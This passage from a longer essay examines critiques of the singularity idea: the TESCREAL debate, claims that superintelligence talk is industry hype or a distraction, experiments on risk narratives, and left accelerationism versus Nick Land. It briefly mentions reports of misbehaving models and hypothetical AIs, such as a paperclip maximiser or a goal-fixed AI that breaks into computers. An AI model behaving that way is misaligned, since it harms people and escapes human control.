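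In the best-known reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* in the magazine *Asterisk*, the writer Ozy Brennan grants that people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders may not notice. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both expect AI to decide the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both accept elections. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle the galaxy. Globaïa gives the same caution in its simplified guide to the paper and adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

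Brennan also argues that hope doesn't make a movement sinister or religious, since atheists have long found meaning in trying to improve the world. Brennan thinks the main disagreement is about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it", because someone who thinks AI might cause human extinction within 30 years will worry more about AI than about climate change, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change.

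Longtermist philosophy doesn't change how likely an intelligence explosion is, but it can greatly change how much a small chance matters. Brennan accepts this for climate change, observing that a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction should trouble a longtermist far more than other people. Some longtermist calculations have used much smaller numbers. Bostrom's institute at Oxford once argued that reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth more than a billion lives. A reader who gives an intelligence explosion a 10% chance doesn't need longtermism to justify concern, but a reader who puts the chance at one in a billion does.

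### Classifying the forecasters

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who writes about the harm that algorithms do, made a related argument in "Know Thy Futurist", which Boston Review published in October 2017. She sorted futurists by whether they believe in a singularity and whether they worry about the future. Kurzweil and other rich enthusiasts believe in it and are not worried, while rationalists and many effective altruists believe in it and are worried. A third group sells optimism about technology without mentioning a singularity. The fourth, which includes O'Neil, does not believe in a singularity but worries about what algorithms already do. It consists mostly of "women, gay men, and people of color" and has little money or influence.

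O'Neil called the predictions "overtly religious". She argued that they come from rich white men who have never been oppressed and fear only death and disease, so they dream of defeating both. Meanwhile, algorithms help decide who gets a job and who goes to prison. She concluded that for the average person there is no difference between a singularity and a world in which software already puts them at a disadvantage.

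Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and rationalist blogger, replied on Slate Star Codex with *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*. He mainly objected that O'Neil never gave a reason why a singularity would or would not happen. He compared her essay to an article that divides climate scientists into those who study drowned cities and those who study hurricanes, then asks the reader to choose a side based on their ethnicity. He also rejected the idea that the average person would notice no difference, since a bad singularity would kill that person. As a warning, he described a 1733 novel by the Irish clergyman Samuel Madden, set in 1999, that imagined no new technology and used the future mainly to complain about Catholics.

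Alexander is right on the main point, because we could know everything about futurists' incomes, sex lives and reading habits without knowing whether AI can improve AI. O'Neil's classification is more useful for the question she set out to answer, which is whose vision of the future will win political support. A group of similar people can also share a blind spot, which is a reason to ask outsiders to check its work. But the outsiders would have to check the evidence, and O'Neil did not discuss any evidence about a singularity.

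Alexander's reply also shows why the debate sounds religious to outsiders. He wrote that he would promise readers infinite wealth and immortality if such words still meant anything after a good singularity, and that people may "turn into gods". He was partly joking, but his enthusiasm is obvious.

### What the comparison explains

The religious background explains the appeal of this language better than the technical arguments do, since nothing in Ord's equations implies that the dead will return. Geraci found that intelligent machines do not inevitably inspire such hopes. In Japan, Shinto allows that objects may contain spirits, and a well-known roboticist wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. People there could welcome robots into ordinary life without expecting to escape their own bodies. For a few people, AI is literally a religion. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession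 With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* reports that the engineer Anthony Levandowski closed his AI church in 2021 and revived it in 2023, when he said that a "couple thousand people" were joining him.

The comparison also helps explain why dates attract so much attention. A forecast such as "35% to 65% before 2028" is hard to remember, while a single year gives people something to hope for, prepare for or dread. That may be one reason why the title "AI 2027" became better known than its authors' later median dates. But giving a date doesn't make someone a prophet, since engineers and epidemiologists give dates too. How forecasters react to new evidence matters more. The AI Futures Project, for example, has moved its dates in both directions and explained why. A group that only postponed its date, and never said what had gone wrong, would deserve the comparison much more.

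The most harmful inheritance is probably the belief that the outcome is inevitable. Becker observes that Kurzweil writes about what technology will do and hardly ever about what people could choose. He compares this attitude to a video game in which every civilization works through the same fixed list of inventions. He argues that even Moore's law held for so long because executives decided to keep to it and spent enormous sums doing so. Believing that nobody can change the future benefits the people who build the machines, because it frees them of responsibility for the outcome. Good makes the same mistake when he writes "unquestionably", as does Vinge when he moves from possibility to certainty. Chalmers avoided it by allowing that people might decide not to build such systems.

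## The charge that the singularity is industry hype

Many technology critics make two claims about superintelligence that are easy to confuse. The hype claim is that AI companies promote superintelligence to raise money, attract staff and shape regulation. The distraction claim is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and bad working conditions. Either claim can be true without the other. A company could exaggerate its technology without distracting anyone from these harms, and a sincere warning could still take up time that a parliament would otherwise spend on them.

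### Who gains from the story

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan's December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, makes both claims and supports them with a history. In his account, it begins in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, the American think tank where strategists simulated nuclear war. People there learned to think of intelligence as pure calculation, detached from culture and politics. Good added the feedback loop, Yudkowsky's circle built an elaborate theory around it, Bostrom's book made it respectable, and effective altruist donors paid for research and helped believers into government. Executives then found the theory useful. A company that says it is building humanity's last invention can ask investors to ignore normal measures of success, and if it says the invention is also dangerous, it can pose as humanity's reluctant guardian. O'Sullivan calls this "politics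 masked as predictions".

O'Sullivan reads self-improving machines into von Neumann's remark, which didn't mention them. More importantly, the history counts against the simplest form of the hype claim, that the AI industry invented the idea. Turing, Good and Vinge described machines that surpass their makers decades before companies were raising money to build them, though the industry may have since spread the idea.

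Cory Doctorow, the science-fiction writer and technology activist, explains the financial motive in more detail in his lecture *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (Pluralistic, 2025). Investors pay more for a company they expect to grow. By his figures, each dollar that Amazon earned was worth $36 on the stock market, while a dollar earned by Target, a retailer that had stopped growing, was worth $10. A growing company can also use its expensive shares to buy rivals and hire staff. But a company that already has 90% of its market has little room left to grow, and investors can quickly sell its shares. When Facebook reported slightly slow growth in early 2022, its value fell by $240 billion in a day. Doctorow concludes that such companies always need a new growth story, and he lists several, from video and cryptocurrency to AI and now "super-intelligence".

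Doctorow thinks AI executives "love" people who warn of extinction because an AI powerful enough to destroy the world must also be able to make a great deal of money. He adds that a rule against destroying the world costs a company nothing, because no business plan includes income from doing so. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the effects of algorithms, makes a similar argument. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), says that worrying about superintelligence is convenient for companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't.

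This argument leaves out the most expensive possibility for the companies, which is that governments believe the warning and act on it before anyone knows whether it is true. A ban on destroying humanity would indeed cost the companies nothing, but it would cost them money if governments banned training larger models or letting AI do AI research.

### What the hype claim predicts

If companies warn of disaster mainly to impress people, we would expect them to keep building while they warn, and they do. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called for an industry-wide pause in June 2026 while it was preparing to go public. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that several chief executives called for a slowdown in the following months while their companies released new models. It also reports that in one sample week in July, about 6% of the computing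 power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, a small share for a company that thinks its product might end the human race.

But a sincere company might behave in much the same way if it feared that a less careful rival would get there first. O'Sullivan considers this reasoning self-serving, since it lets a company present moving fast as being careful, and he may be right. Still, we can't tell whether a company believes its warnings from the fact that it keeps building, because it would do much the same either way.

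Anthropic's filing to offer shares to the public is a better test. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of the 335 pages in the October filing describe risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have to disclose what could go wrong, and a long list protects them if investors later sue, so these warnings need not be the marketing ploy Doctorow describes. Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, played the danger down and promoted recursive self-improvement, which he describes as the core of the business plan.

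So Anthropic's sales pitch supports half of the hype claim. The company has a strong financial reason to make investors believe in the feedback loop, which is a reason for outsiders to discount its enthusiasm. Warnings of extinction seem harder to sell to investors. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst, told the Los Angeles Times in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that misbehaving models gave small investors "every reason to question that path". A milder kind of safety does sell. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's view that business customers want models they can easily understand and control.

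Some companies have also been cautious to their own disadvantage. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI held back a new model in late September after it did poorly in safety evaluations. A sceptic who calls this marketing too would be counting both releasing a model and withholding it as hype, and the charge would then no longer predict anything. METR also concluded in its investigation that one company's risk report understated how much the company's research had sped up. A company that wanted to exaggerate self-improvement would be unlikely to publish such a report.

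### People with other interests

The charge of hype is harder to apply to people who do not sell AI. Yoshua Bengio, an academic who shared the Turing Award for work on the methods behind current AI, began publicly warning of catastrophe alongside many of his peers. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he recalls many debates on the question with his friend Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, who disagrees with him. O'Sullivan points out that universities want industry money and that young researchers go where the funding and prestige are. Those incentives could explain why a doctoral student chooses to study superintelligence, but they are a poor explanation for Bengio's warnings, because he had already won the field's highest honour for other work.

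*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This doesn't prove that the arguments for concern are good. Reading them may persuade experts, or experts who are already worried may be the ones who read them.

The hype claim is even harder to reconcile with the views of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Nvidia makes most of its money from the AI boom, so if talk of superintelligence were simply good for business, he should be one of its keenest promoters. Instead, he told Axios (2026) that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic 'complete nonsense'*, he also said that talk of a singularity is "all made up". Huang does share some of the critics' suspicions,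 and told Axios that some companies hope for regulation "to their advantage".

Huang has a financial motive too. PC Gamer reports that he complained to an interviewer that stories about the end of the world were "scaring people from making investments in AI". Such fear could slow chip purchases or lead to rules that restrict chip sales. A financial interest isn't enough to refute a claim. If it were, Amodei's warning and Huang's denial would both be false, which is impossible because they contradict each other on whether AI could end humanity.

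A financial motive, like a religious one, is a reason to check a claim but doesn't refute it. A careful reader would give little weight to Altman's announcement that the singularity has arrived, more to OpenAI's figures on how often its agents fail, and the most to measurements that outsiders can repeat. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum review of Doctorow's 2026 book, makes the same objection to him. It accepts most of what he says about who controls AI and who suffers from it, but argues that he treats this as evidence that catastrophic risk is imaginary.

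Doctorow makes a better argument in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), which he wrote after debating Bengio in Montreal. He asks believers how they would know they had lost the wager. By his count, people had already spent more than $1.4 trillion pursuing superintelligence. If trillions more bring nothing, its promoters can still say that the next trillion will achieve it. His question is fair, and anyone who asks for money or laws based on a forecast should be able to answer it. Some forecasters now can. The AI Futures Project, for example, will have to explain itself if 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher or a deliberate slowdown. Altman's claim that the singularity is already here has no such test.

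### If the bubble bursts

Doctorow is confident that AI is a financial bubble. He says that companies are selling a promise that AI will replace well-paid workers, that it can't do this, and that a handful of these companies keep passing the same $100 billion around. The Tyee's *Cory Doctorow Predicts AI Bubble Will Burst* (2026) recounts one of his examples, Nvidia, which lost $600 billion of its value in a single day in 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a far cheaper chatbot.

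Anthropic's accounts, as Mowshowitz summarises them, support some of this and contradict the rest. The company had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $131 billion of it. In the first half of the year, its operations brought in more cash than they used. It reported a loss of over $80 billion for the same period, but $72 billion of that came from accounting rules that record a loss when investors' rights to its shares become more valuable. These figures do not fit Doctorow's picture of a business that loses money on every model.

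His point about circular money fits the facts better. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, which has promised to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic's commitments for computing power total roughly $800 billion. Its revenue between July and September was $16.8 billion, and at that rate it would take about twelve years to bring in that much. Anthropic can pay only if it keeps growing very fast, and if it stops growing, its suppliers will lose money too.

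Even a severe crash would not show that an intelligence explosion is impossible. A bubble means investors have paid too much, which can happen with technologies that work. Doctorow himself gets fast home internet over fibre-optic cable left behind by WorldCom, a telephone company that collapsed in a fraud. A crash would probably delay an explosion, because companies would buy fewer chips and cancel some of their largest experiments. But the existing chips would remain, and Doctorow expects them to become very cheap. Researchers who could improve AI through better software might then get more computing power per dollar.

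### Testing the distraction claim on readers

The distraction claim has become mainstream. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic reply to its supporters, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". O'Sullivan's examples include warehouse workers who lose their jobs because software rates them as too slow, and content moderators who suffer psychological trauma from screening videos of abuse. A society that forgot these people because it was worried about superintelligence would be making a serious mistake.

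Whether people do forget is partly an empirical question, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in three experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people online between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans for the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Three groups of participants read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose ones to fit the data.

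If the distraction claim is true of readers, headlines about extinction should lower the ratings for immediate harms. The table gives the average change in each rating after people read such headlines.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
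| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential danger somewhat more seriously, and Hoes and Gilardi found the same when they repeated the experiment. Three of the four ratings in the table rose both times. The fourth, the impact of immediate harms, fell by 0.42 points in the second study, as the distraction claim predicts. This fall narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. It did not appear in the larger third study, where the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. That range excludes a fall as large as 0.42 but allows a small one.

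The article's title is therefore a little too definite, since the experiments rule out a large effect on readers more convincingly than a small one. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, arguing that one worry about AI usually strengthens another. The first study gives some support for this, because headlines about extinction also raised people's estimates of AI's capability to do immediate harm. But that increase was smaller in the third study and no longer statistically significant after correction.

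In all groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and reached a similar conclusion. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that concern rises when messages mention jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, fear of superintelligence is unlikely to distract most people from everyday worries, and it is also a rather poor way to advertise AI.

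These experiments measured reactions immediately after people read a few headlines, so they can't show the effects of years of coverage. Ratings also make distraction harder to detect, because a participant can give every danger a nine. Front-page space and ministers' time are limited, so attention to one issue can displace attention to another. The experiments also didn't study the people whose attention matters most here, such as editors, legislators and the heads of foundations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, therefore concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

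### Budgets and laws

Loi and colleagues offer some evidence about institutions. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme also placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people who worry about superintelligence have money and access. To show that they distract from other problems, one would also have to know where the money and attention would otherwise have gone. A donor who lost interest in AI safety might fund malaria treatment instead of research on biased algorithms. The adviser could have influenced policy, but we can't tell from his job what he recommended or which other bill suffered.

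O'Sullivan's evidence from legislation is mixed. He notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination but placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models. Britain set up a taskforce whose mandate, he says, centred on extreme risks. But he concedes that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms and gives only a section to the dangers of the most powerful models. The House of Lords adopted the critics' position. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though a committee added that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

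Tracking budgets and parliamentary calendars over time would provide better evidence. If foundations cut grants for research on discrimination as they increased those for AI safety, or if bills on workplace surveillance stalled whenever a committee took up superintelligence, the distraction claim would have strong support. If both kinds of work grew together, as they might when AI becomes a bigger political issue, the claim would look much weaker. O'Sullivan's and AlgorithmWatch's examples don't show which of these has happened.

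Loi and colleagues have a more fundamental reason to expect conflict. In some longtermist calculations, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive today, so a foundation that followed them strictly would neglect present harms on principle. But a legislator who fears an intelligence explosion within a few years doesn't need longtermism to justify concern. Loi and colleagues also object that probabilities of such events are personal judgements, unlike the measured frequencies of coin tosses. They are right, and forecasters should say so more often, but a government that decides to ignore the danger is also relying on a judgement about how likely it is.

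Loi and colleagues themselves connect the two kinds of risk. Human rights violations can weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy may be unable to cooperate against a threat to its existence. AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously and objects to making AGI the sole focus. O'Sullivan would require developers to demonstrate that a system is safe before they release it, and would consider international limits on the most dangerous research. Many people who fear superintelligence want the same things. Doctorow proposed to Bengio that they first build open, publicly accountable technology to break the power of today's corporations, and offered to help him fight a dangerous superintelligence if one still threatened after that.

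Only some measures suit both sides. Expensive licences for powerful models might reduce the risk of an accident, but they might also protect the largest companies from competition, which Huang and many technology critics suspect is what the companies want. Requiring companies to report accidents, or to let outside investigators inspect their systems, would be useful whether the danger is a biased hiring program or an AI that builds its own successor.

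## Why left accelerationists reject the singularity

Most left accelerationists reject the idea of a singularity, even though they want machines to take over as much work as possible and a self-improving machine could do all intellectual work. The disagreement began with the British philosopher Nick Land, who expected capitalism to bring about a singularity and get rid of humanity in the process. Left accelerationism started as an attempt to keep his interest in technology while rejecting that outcome.

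The critic Benjamin Noys coined the term "accelerationism" in a 2010 book, and he meant it as a criticism, as David Cunningham recounts in *A Marxist heresy*. Noys was describing several French thinkers of the 1970s who noticed that capitalism tends to dissolve institutions, including its own, and concluded that radicals should intensify it. He summed up their strategy as "the worse the better", in a definition that Alex Williams quoted in the art journal e-flux in 2013. The obvious objection is that the collapse of capitalism would not guarantee a better society.

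### Land's machine

Nick Land taught philosophy at Warwick University in the 1990s and co-founded a research unit there that mixed French theory with cyberpunk fiction and rave culture, according to Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* (2025). His 1994 essay "Meltdown" imagined a technocapital singularity, which Epoch Magazine explains as the point at which markets, machines and intelligence become so closely connected that capitalism seems to run by itself. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona quotes a line Land wrote that year: "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

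In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land describes capitalism as a positive feedback process, in which trade stimulates industry, industry stimulates more trade, and growth speeds up. A thermostat, by contrast, uses negative feedback. It turns the heating down when a room gets too warm, which keeps the temperature about the same. In Land's account, capitalism has no purpose except its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

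Land's feedback loop runs through the whole economy, and the intelligence that emerges from it is capitalism itself, which serves nobody. Good described a much narrower loop in the design of machines, which he hoped would serve people.

Land describes this loop but doesn't measure it or give any reason to think it is strong enough to produce a runaway. Positive feedback alone doesn't produce one. In the standard equation, a system with n = 0.8 also grows faster as it gets larger, yet each doubling takes longer than the last. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model a loop through the economy, and they get a singularity only after they specify how much work machines have taken over and how hard new ideas are to find.

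Land makes a better point about time. If events speed up, as they would in a fast take-off, people will have less time to make decisions than they had in the past, though they tend to assume they will have just as long. Land concludes that doing anything would now take too long, but this doesn't follow, because having less time is also a reason to start early. He told Sobchak that "the only agency that remains is alignment", meaning that people should cooperate with a process they can't command. AI safety researchers use the word differently, for making AI pursue the goals people intend.

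### The manifesto of 2013

Williams and Nick Srnicek answered Land in their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2013). They treat climate breakdown as the greatest danger, followed by shortages of water and energy and continued financial crisis. They also expect automation, including of intellectual work, to leave capitalism unable to maintain living standards even for the former middle classes of rich countries. They discuss the singularity in only part of a paragraph, where they credit Land with capturing the speed of capitalism better than anyone but call his belief that speed alone could bring about a singularity "myopic yet hypnotising".

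Left accelerationists argue that Land confuses speed with acceleration. Speed means doing more of the same within the fixed rules of capitalism. Acceleration, as they use the word, also requires people to choose a direction by experimenting with ways to reach a different kind of economy, though these experiments might fail. A company that uses AI to produce ten times as many advertisements has only gained speed. An example of changing direction would be a society using AI to shorten the working week to three days.

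Williams and Srnicek's sense of "acceleration" differs from the mathematical one, in which progress accelerates whenever its growth rate rises, whatever its purpose. If AI took over all the research at one company and set off self-sustaining acceleration, they would call it mere speed as long as the company kept chasing profit. Their distinction between speed and acceleration concerns the purpose of progress, so it can't show that progress will be slow.

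They also argue that capitalism has begun to hold technology back. Companies fight over patents and sell marginally better gadgets, and nobody has the three-hour working day that the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930. In e-flux, Williams also cites the decline of the Soviet and American space programmes, and says that the supposed engine of innovation "has run dry". If that is true, capitalism won't produce a singularity, and Land is wrong about the system he admired.

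Srnicek applied this argument to AI in an October 2017 interview, *Beyond Endless Winter* (Gureev 2018). He said that growth, productivity and profits had been slowing since the 1970s. He thought AI researchers were getting dwindling results from backpropagation, a decades-old method of adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors, and he considered another AI winter quite possible. That was a reasonable guess, since the systems of 2017 usually failed outside the single task they had learned. But developers still train their models with backpropagation, and by 2026 those models were proving famous theorems. The wider economy may still be stagnating, since most industries can grow slowly while a few laboratories make very rapid progress.

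Left accelerationists reject the singularity mainly for political reasons. Williams and Srnicek write that technology is necessary but "never sufficient without socio-political action". They criticise techno-utopians who expect faster progress to end social conflict automatically, and want to use technology to win such conflicts instead. They value automation as a way to free people from wage labour. That requires somebody to take control of the machines and share what they produce, and Land's singularity leaves nobody to do so.

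A fast take-off would also be a problem for their strategy. Workers can bargain because employers need them. If AI replaced most workers before the left had won any control over it, the left would lose its strongest means of winning that control. So the speed of AI progress matters to left accelerationists even if they care only about who owns the machines.

Their own standards also give them reason to look more closely at the forecasts. The manifesto defends quantification, calls economic modelling a necessity and urges the left to become literate in it. Since nobody can predict the exact results of an action, Williams and Srnicek propose working with ranges of probable outcomes. Ord and Chan and colleagues take a very similar approach in their models of AI research. Williams and Srnicek also hope that humanity will expand beyond the Earth and beyond "our immediate bodily forms", an ambition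 also found in the ideologies that Gebru and Torres criticise.

Land replied that the manifesto depends on a "wholly artificial distinction" between capitalism and technological acceleration. He argued that whatever consistently speeds up society is capital by nature, so no left accelerationism can make much progress. But this makes his claim true by definition. If a public laboratory without shareholders built a self-improving AI and shared the benefits equally, Land would have to call the laboratory capital, so his argument does not show that such a laboratory is impossible.

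### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a newer movement in the technology industry with very different politics. Its supporters want companies to develop AI without restraint, so as to reach superintelligence and solve humanity's greatest problems. *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), from the site Science and Culture Today, describes the investor Marc Andreessen as a supporter of some form of accelerationism. Andreessen also calls Land a "patron saint" of his thinking, as Sobchak notes. But the philosopher Vincent Lê, whom the site quotes, stresses how far Land's ideas are from the accelerationism that is now popular. The main differences are these:

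| Position | What drives progress | What a superintelligence would do | What governments should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Capitalism, which nobody controls | Discard humanity | Stop resisting the process |
| Effective accelerationists | Companies free of restrictions | Solve humanity's problems | Avoid slowing AI down |
| Williams and Srnicek | Technology under collective control | No part in their programme | Plan the economy and direct technology |

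By 2017 Srnicek had given up on the word "accelerationism". He told Gureev that it had become useless because it could mean anything to anyone, and he doubted that left and right accelerationism had enough in common to be branches of one project.

### Which objections concern whether it could happen

Left accelerationists and the critics close to them reject the singularity for four main reasons. They say the idea removes human agency, treats a social process as a natural one, belongs to the political right, and ignores how slowly people adopt technology and who owns it.

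The loss of agency is a reason to oppose a singularity, but it doesn't show that one can't happen. Reza Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher and former follower of Land, develops the objection in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemical talk on the site Triple Ampersand. He accuses Land of treating whatever wins as right because it wins. Negarestani concedes that events can reach a point where no amount of thinking can master them, but he argues that people can still design procedures for questioning decisions and repairing mistakes. This answers Land's advice to surrender. It also weakens the claim that an intelligence explosion is inevitable, since people who can still intervene might decide not to start one.

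People can also lose agency gradually. A critic in Spike Art Magazine thinks Land's prediction has in some sense come true without any "Big Bang of singularity", through the erosion of human intellect and of protection for workers. That may be right, but a gradual loss of power wouldn't prevent a sudden one later, and could make one more likely if people got used to leaving decisions to machines.

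The complaint that singularity writers mistake a social process for a natural one is partly relevant to whether an explosion could happen. Srnicek told Gureev that technology can't be separated from the social structure around it. In Ord's model, for example, the supply of chips depends on investors, export controls and the towns that accept or refuse data centres. The rate at which ideas get harder to find probably depends much less on who owns the laboratory. So the social argument is a good reason to distrust any date extrapolated from a curve, since a financial crash or a new law could change the curve, but it doesn't show that r is below 1.

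The singularity's association with the right doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion could happen, because a feedback loop in AI research would work the same way whatever its owners believed. Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, asks whether a new, technofascist pattern of power is forming around the technology giants and the "spectre" of superintelligence. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, connect hopes for superintelligence with the right-wing libertarianism of Silicon Valley. Such work can help explain who wants to build superintelligence and for whose benefit.

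Boucher and McAvan's main example also shows that the idea doesn't belong only to the right. Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg all admire the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, in which superintelligent Minds look after a society without money or compulsory work. Banks was a socialist who hated the super-rich, so the left has its own popular picture of superintelligence, which billionaires borrowed. Boucher and McAvan's more serious worry is that the novels make it seem normal for machines to govern on people's behalf. That objection would apply just as much to a publicly owned superintelligence.

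### Ownership and the value of a lead

Srnicek's 2026 book *Silicon Empires* concentrates on ownership and slow adoption. *AI interregnum*, a review by Čerkez (2026) in the journal Radical Philosophy, summarises the book's picture of the industry as four layers, from the bottom up: chips, data centres, models and applications. In chips, Nvidia has had up to 92% of the market for graphics processors. In data centres, Microsoft, Amazon and Google share about 64% of the world's cloud computing. Competition is stronger among the makers of models and applications, but many of them depend on the same three companies, which provided two-thirds of the $27 billion invested in AI in 2023.

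Srnicek agrees with the political scientist Jeffrey Ding that countries gain more in the long run from spreading a new technology through their industries than from inventing it first. He therefore thinks China, which concentrates on putting AI to use, might eventually do better than the United States, with its focus on the most advanced models.

This argument assumes that a lead in invention is soon lost. In The Blockchain Socialist's *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek*, a 2026 podcast interview, Srnicek imagined Europe spending $200 billion on an excellent model and a better one appearing three months later. At the present pace of progress, that is a good reason not to join the race. But in an intelligence explosion, three months could bring years' worth of ordinary progress, and the leader's AI would do the research that extended its lead. Whether adoption matters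 more than invention therefore depends on how strong the feedback loop is, so one can't dismiss the loop by pointing to the importance of adoption.

Concentrated ownership doesn't make an explosion less likely either. A company that owns both the best AI researchers and the chips for their experiments is better placed to start one than a hundred small companies. Srnicek's research on who controls the chips therefore helps show where an explosion might begin and which companies a government would have to regulate.

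### Negarestani on what intelligence is

Negarestani's first book, published in 2008, still followed Land, as Lê describes in *Spirit in the Crypt*, but he later became one of Land's most thorough opponents. In e-flux, Williams reports an early objection of Negarestani's, one of the few in this debate that concern the mechanism itself. Computers work in separate steps and round off quantities, whereas many natural processes are continuous. When a computer simulates a complex system such as the weather, a tiny rounding error can grow until the simulation no longer resembles the real thing. On this view, algorithms that amplify themselves can't produce the runaway Land expects.

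Ord's work on generation time partly supports the point about separate steps. If each round of growth takes some minimum time, growth never becomes infinite at any date, though it can still be extremely fast. The point about rounding is weaker, since an AI can find a better training method without a perfect simulation of the world, just as a weather forecast can be useful without being perfect.

Negarestani's main case is philosophical, and he made it in his 2018 book *Intelligence and Spirit*. It is not a case against AGI, which he treats as a serious programme for philosophy. The book follows an imaginary AI called Kanzi as it grows from infancy to maturity through education, an approach that goes back to a suggestion of Turing's. Moynihan (2019), in *The Child is the Parent of the Geist*, a long review, uses the book to argue that common fears of superintelligence confuse the power to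 be correct with mere power. In outline, the argument runs:

1. A being is intelligent in the full sense only if it answers to standards of correctness and can revise its beliefs and aims by them.
2. A machine that does nothing except maximise a reward doesn't answer to any such standard.
3. So that machine is not intelligent in the full sense.
4. So a superintelligence that pursues a senseless goal for ever is a confused idea.

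Moynihan criticises the idea of the "paperclip maximiser", a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. He argues that Bostrom can call such a machine superintelligent only because Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at finding means to an end. Negarestani's definition may well be the better account of what makes a mind valuable. But refusing to call a machine intelligent doesn't make it safe. If it can break into computers and design better AI, it is dangerous whether or not it responds to reasons.

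The argument would be more relevant if a machine had to be able to revise its own aims to do good research. The CRUX experiments slightly support part of this idea, because their agents had trouble responding to criticism and giving up unproductive directions. But correcting beliefs is different from correcting purposes. Chemists have tested their hypotheses with great care while developing nerve gas. An AI could likewise become very good at finding its mistakes about machine learning without ever questioning its goal. Negarestani's case therefore bears more on what kind of AGI people should want to build than on which kinds are possible.

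### Bastani's abundance and *Inhuman Power*

The left doesn't need a singularity to imagine a world without scarcity. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the British journalist Aaron Bastani argues that automation, solar power, asteroid mining, gene editing and food grown from cells could make the necessities of life extremely cheap. Public ownership and free basic services would ensure that everyone benefits. Like Kurzweil, Bastani relies on costs continuing to fall steeply, and his forecast has the same weakness because such trends end. But it doesn't require machines that redesign themselves, so a reader who rejects an intelligence explosion can still accept most of his programme.

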